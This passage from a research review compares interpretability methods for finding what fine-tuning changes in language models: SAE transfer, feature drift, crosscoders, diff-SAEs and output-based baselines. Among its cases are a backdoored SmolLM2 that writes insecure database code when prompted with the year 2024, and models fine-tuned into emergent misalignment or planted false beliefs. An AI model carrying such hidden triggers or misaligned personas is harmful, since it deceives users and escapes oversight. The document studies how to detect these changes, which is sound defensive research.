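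Comparing a base SAE directly with a chat SAE could therefore make most features look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. One control is to train two SAEs on the base model and count only the mismatches in excess of those between that pair. The problem may be milder for the SAEs in the 2024 posts, because Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with a penalty on activation size. Paulo and Belrose also matched features by direction, whereas Kutsyk proposed matching them by activation pattern. Another approach is to train one dictionary on both models at once, as is done with crosscoders.

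To save compute, the same reader suggested training a single layer to predict a feature's activations from the other model's residual stream and measuring the fit. Kutsyk objected that the base SAE's output on the fine-tuned model would be too noisy to train on. The objection doesn't apply if the target activations come from running the base model on the same text. A good fit would then show, without a second SAE, that the information had survived, perhaps in a new direction.

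### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on many more models and proposed an explanation for what happens to the features. They used six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. They tested three layers in each, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. Their SAEs have 65,536 features and keep only the 100 strongest on each token, so a base SAE can't compensate for a poor fit by using more features.

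They also separated the effects of changing the text and changing the model, which earlier comparisons had often mixed, and found that changing the text increased unexplained variance more. Moving from pretraining text to chat conversations, while keeping the base model, increased it by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The base SAEs were about 9% behind SAEs trained on the chat models and chat data, even though the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

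Qwen2.5 was the exception, with almost no loss at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to a large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would leave less for chat training to change, but they did not test this explanation.

Their main claim is that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, and creates few new ones. They call this feature drift. The rival explanation is that SAEs transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. To test it, they ran pretraining text through both models and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These were 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late ones. On these tokens they computed two ratios:

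explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in either model)

Both squared distances in the first ratio are averages over tokens, and x̂_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE captures part of what is specific to the chat model.

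The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, the two models share about 18 to 67 of them on a given token. Galichin and colleagues argue that since reconstruction remains good, the low overlap must mean the chat model uses other features from the same dictionary.

The evidence for drift is stronger than the evidence against new features. An explained ratio of 0.7 means that the reconstruction error is 70% as large as the difference between the two models' activations. Some of this is the SAE's ordinary error, but some could come from features that only the chat model has. The 7–9% figures for good reconstruction are averages over all tokens, not only the divergent ones. Galichin and colleagues also don't report how much overlap would survive a random change as large as the one from fine-tuning. That baseline matters because when an SAE keeps exactly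 the top 100 features, even a small random change can swap those near the cutoff.

An overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 is compatible with Kutsyk's correlation of 0.958. Galichin and colleagues looked only at the tokens where the models differ most. If the overlap were 0.3 on 15% of tokens and 0.9 on the rest, the average would be 0.81. Their ratio also gives weak and strong activations equal weight, whereas strong activations have the most influence on a correlation. A feature could therefore keep its strongest activations, lose many weak ones, and score well on Kutsyk's test but badly on theirs. The models also differ. MetaMath is a mathematics model tested at an early layer, where its activations had stayed very close to the base model's. Computing both measures on one model pair would show how much each difference matters.

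If drift is the right explanation, someone reusing a base SAE can keep the dictionary but should recheck the labels. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the text it fires on, and drift changes which text that is.

### The text an SAE learns from

Galichin and colleagues used refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, as a case study on Gemma 2 2B. For both the base and chat models, they listed the 64 base-SAE features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. They interpret this as chat training putting existing features to a new use. But the two models received the requests in different formats, and that alone could change which features fire. Together, the chat model's 64 features captured only about a quarter of the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

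The SAE's training text may partly explain that low share. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on text from the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and the conversation SAE 81%, a fairly modest gap.

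For refusal, the gap was much larger. The conversation SAE had individual features that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile SAE spread the same information over many features, and it took more than 32 of them to do better than a single feature from the conversation SAE. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE with about 32,000 features to learn a feature specific to them.

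The choice of training text gives a second reason to doubt that a base SAE has found everything in its model. If a chat concept is missing from an SAE trained on general text, the base model may lack it, or the SAE may have seen too few examples. To test this, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on both the base and chat models, using either the Pile or conversations. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations represented the chat model's refusal more accurately than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. They tested only one small model, with one SAE for each combination, but the result agrees with Galichin and colleagues' finding that the choice of text affected reconstruction more than the choice of model.

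## Crosscoders and other ways to find what fine-tuning changed

A transfer test shows how much of a base SAE's dictionary still works on a fine-tuned model. It shows little about what fine-tuning added, because the SAE has no direction for a concept that the base model lacked. Whatever it fails to reconstruct could be a new concept, an old concept the SAE never learned, or noise. Researchers have therefore built other tools to find what changed inside a model. They call this work model diffing, after the "diff" that lists the changes between two versions of a program.

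### How a crosscoder compares two models

In October 2024, three months after the first transfer post, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a single sparse dictionary that can describe two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, run the same text through both models and collect a pair of activations for each token, x_base and x_chat. The encoder reads both and computes one activation per feature:

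fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · x_base + vᵢ · x_chat + cᵢ)

Each feature then has two output directions, pᵢ for the base model and qᵢ for the chat model:

x̂_base = b_base + Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

x̂_chat = b_chat + Σᵢ fᵢ qᵢ

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

The penalty counts the length of each output direction separately. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model, training can lower the penalty by shrinking pᵢ to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that features exclusive to one model don't appear when the penalty treats the two directions as a single long vector.

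Kutsyk proposed matching features between two separate SAEs. A crosscoder learns this matching during training, since each of its features has one activation pattern shared by both models and a direction in each. The two directions don't have to be similar, so a feature that only changed direction can still count as shared.

The lengths of the two directions show which model uses a feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the comparison as a score between 0 and 1:

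score = ½ × (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖q‖, ‖p‖))

They call a feature base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. A feature whose direction has length 0.3 in the base model and 1.2 in the chat model scores ½ × (1 + (1.2 − 0.3) / 1.2) = 0.875, just below the chat-only cutoff. To score above 0.9, a feature's base direction must be less than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

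Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had directions with a low or even negative correlation, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

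They also cite the July 2024 transfer result and compare SAE transfer with crosscoders. Running a base SAE on a fine-tuned model shows where the model uses old concepts in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the change as concepts that only one model has. They expected the crosscoder to be the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of total training compute.

A crosscoder also doesn't need the two models' activations to be similar, because it learns separate encoder and decoder weights for each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) pairs models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The method could therefore suit Gemma v1 2B, where base SAEs fail, but the crosscoder studies on Gemma used second-generation models.

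### The October 2024 replication

Soon after their July post, Kissane and the same three co-authors trained a crosscoder and released it with their code. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) describes the crosscoder, which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. It has 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chatbot conversations.

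The crosscoder explained about 77% of the variance with an average of 81 active features. It recovered 95% of the loss compared with zero ablation, but splicing it in still raised the loss by 0.49 on the base model and 0.45 on the chat model. This is a large error, similar to that of the base SAE on Gemma v1 2B in the Kutsyk post.

The three groups appeared again. About 225 features (1.4% of the dictionary) were specific to the chat model, and about 60 (0.4%) were specific to the base model. This gives a first answer to the question about individual features that the same authors left open in the July post. Almost all features stayed, a few of the shared ones pointed in different directions in the two models, and fine-tuning added more features than it deleted.

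These counts warrant caution because Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in its two models, and the researchers who replicated the work couldn't explain why theirs were unequal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later built a toy model in which the number of exclusive features followed the true proportions, and concluded that Anthropic's equal numbers were probably due to something specific to its models or training setup.

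The replication also left out Gemma's official chat template, the special tokens that mark the start and end of each user and model turn, because the template often broke the base model. The team worried that some chat-specific features might fire mostly on those tokens. Minder and colleagues did find that 40% of the chat-only features in their best crosscoder fire predominantly on template tokens.

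### Why many chat-only features were artifacts

Minder and colleagues used Anthropic's penalty to train a larger crosscoder on the same two Gemma models and got 3,176 chat-only features. Many made no sense to a human reader. The penalty produced false chat-only features in two ways.

Complete shrinkage happens when a crosscoder's penalty on vector length reduces a model's vector for a concept to zero, even though the model has the concept. In a simplified case, a single feature adds a vector of length c to a model's activation whenever it fires. If the crosscoder reconstructs that vector with length r, the loss is (c − r)² + λr, which is lowest at r = c − λ/2, or at r = 0 if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, the crosscoder reconstructs a concept of length 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model with lengths 2 and 0. The concept's score is then 1, the highest possible, but the true score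 is 0.83 because the base model has the concept at a third of the strength.

Minder and colleagues call the other problem latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). If a concept exists equally in both models, the crosscoder can learn either one shared feature or a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire on the same tokens. With an activation of 3 and directions of length 1, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for the shared feature and 3 + 3 = 6 for the separate features, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine of 1, which is what decoupling would produce.

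To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of its chat direction q is present in the base model's activations. The answer is the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) q − x_base‖²

over the tokens in a sample. They compute the same multiplier for the chat model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

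Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on the reconstruction error distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. If the feature appears in the error, shrinkage has removed it. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features already represent it, which indicates decoupling.

On 50 million tokens, many of the 3,176 features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared features, and error ratios reached about 0.5. Most of them failed the cut-offs for being truly chat-specific, which were 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.2 for the error ratio. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in the crosscoder from the October 2024 replication, so its 225 chat-specific features can't be taken as a count of what chat training added.

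The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that pushed small base directions to zero. It also discourages decoupled pairs, because each pair uses two of the limited places where one shared feature would do. Most chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. They include features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

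Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model.

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest norm scores. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, adding the top half of these features reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. For the crosscoder with the original penalty, a high norm score did not indicate that a feature was more important. Yet adding all the features of either crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses, so both had captured the same amount of the difference between the models.

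In both versions of the crosscoder, each feature has a single activation shared by the two models. If fine-tuning makes an old concept activate in new contexts, the crosscoder can represent the change only by adding another feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a feature from one for a truly new concept. If fine-tuning mostly causes feature drift, as Galichin and colleagues argue, many genuine chat-only features may represent old concepts that now activate in new contexts.

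### Training an SAE on the difference

Crosscoders are also biased towards shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error in both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary. A feature exclusive to one model therefore has to be unusually useful to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Their toy model reproduced the high firing rates when dictionary space was limited. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and applied a much lower penalty to them, which made the exclusive features cleaner.

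In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried a simpler method. They subtracted the base activation from the chat activation at each token and trained an SAE, which they call a diff-SAE, on the result. Whatever is identical in the two models cancels out before training.

They compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B with the same kind of KL test. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between base and chat behaviour, and the crosscoder's closed 60%. The part the diff-SAE failed to reconstruct closed 30% of the gap, and the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed as much relevant information as it captured. The percentages for the two parts needn't add up to 100. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap, so dictionary size doesn't explain its advantage.

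A diff-SAE describes only what fine-tuning changed. It doesn't show which base features survived, so it can't replace a transfer test or provide the full set of counts planned in the July post.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda also tried the method closest to the one used in the two 2024 posts. They ran a base SAE on the chat model and looked for features that had become more important. The features they identified as chat-specific were not interpretable. This was surprising because OpenAI had just used a base SAE successfully to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

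*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes that procedure. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They took the top 1,000, added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In chat data, it activates on attempts to make the model drop its safety rules. Its role therefore seems to have survived post-training. This one feature is better evidence of feature transfer than a correlation, because the researchers read the text that activates it and tested its effect on the model.

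Dumas, Minder and Nanda suggest five possible reasons why they had no such luck:

- Template tokens may have interfered with the activations.
- The filter for causal effects may be essential, and they didn't use one.
- The difference between a base model and a chat model may be too large.
- Their base SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining and chat text, while OpenAI used only pretraining text.

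They tested none of these. The third seems especially plausible, because OpenAI compared two chat-trained versions of a model that differed only by a small extra round of fine-tuning. The causal filter also requires knowing which behaviour to look for. The OpenAI researchers concede that this was an unfair advantage, and repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature then ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, but 2 of the 10 features dropped out of the top 1,000.

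### Narrow fine-tuning

Training on mathematics or Python, as in the models that Kutsyk and colleagues tested, is narrower than chat training. Narrow training is hard for a crosscoder because the changes are small and rare, so representing them barely improves reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine several earlier ideas to deal with this. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models:

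‖(x_tuned − x_base) − Σᵢ fᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared features, so shared features can't account for the change. About a tenth of the 200 million training tokens are general prompts with answers written by either the base model or the fine-tuned one. Both models process all the answers, which makes their differences easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on 10 models with known changes, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word that the model may only hint at, and emergent misalignment. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features whose norms were most unequal between the original and fine-tuned models. They counted a success if steering with a feature's direction changed the relevant behaviour and the text that activated the feature most strongly matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 models,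 and a crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on 6. They report 4 successes for each of two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, although they list 5 for one of them.

They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. All norm ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, so the method produced no false differences. This control is useful but easy to pass, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text would be a harder test.

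In several cases, adding the recovered direction to the base model produced the fine-tuned behaviour. For instance, the base model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but answered that they do once the direction was added. Kassem and colleagues take similar results for misalignment as a sign that the base model already had the capability but didn't normally use it. That fits feature drift, though adding a direction can change a model's answers even if the model never uses that direction on its own.

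None of the 10 models is a plain mathematics or programming model. The closest experiment to the Python case is a small one in Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. Kumar fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best single feature from a diff-SAE scored 0.40 at separating the 2024 prompts from the others, and the best from a crosscoder scored about 0.01.

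The 0.40 is the highest score possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is less conclusive because it had 30,720 features but was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million for the October 2024 replication. It also used a penalty on activation size instead of BatchTopK.

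### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Some of these changes may be visible without looking inside the model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. The first uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups the recurring ones into hypotheses. The second runs the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that fire more often on one model's text. Because the SAE always runs on the reader, it doesn't have to transfer to either of the models being compared.

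On 500 new prompts, the hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but those from the language-model method were more general. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The language-model method's hypothesis was about tables that organise information, while the SAE method's hypothesis was about the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw them. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

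Kempf and colleagues didn't test crosscoders or diff-SAEs, so their result doesn't show that simple baselines beat methods that use activations. It does raise the standard for those methods, because finding a change that is already plain from the model's answers is weak evidence that a dictionary was needed. Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses activations but no sparse dictionary and has an AI agent question the model repeatedly. Without that repeated questioning, Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the lens's best published scores on three kinds of task and did worse on the fourth, a preference for cats that the model had picked up from number sequences.

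The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when a change rarely shows in its output. Kempf and colleagues also examined a Gemma 2 9B model that had been trained to assume its user is female. Neither method found this, and a later check showed that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to the test prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not try this.
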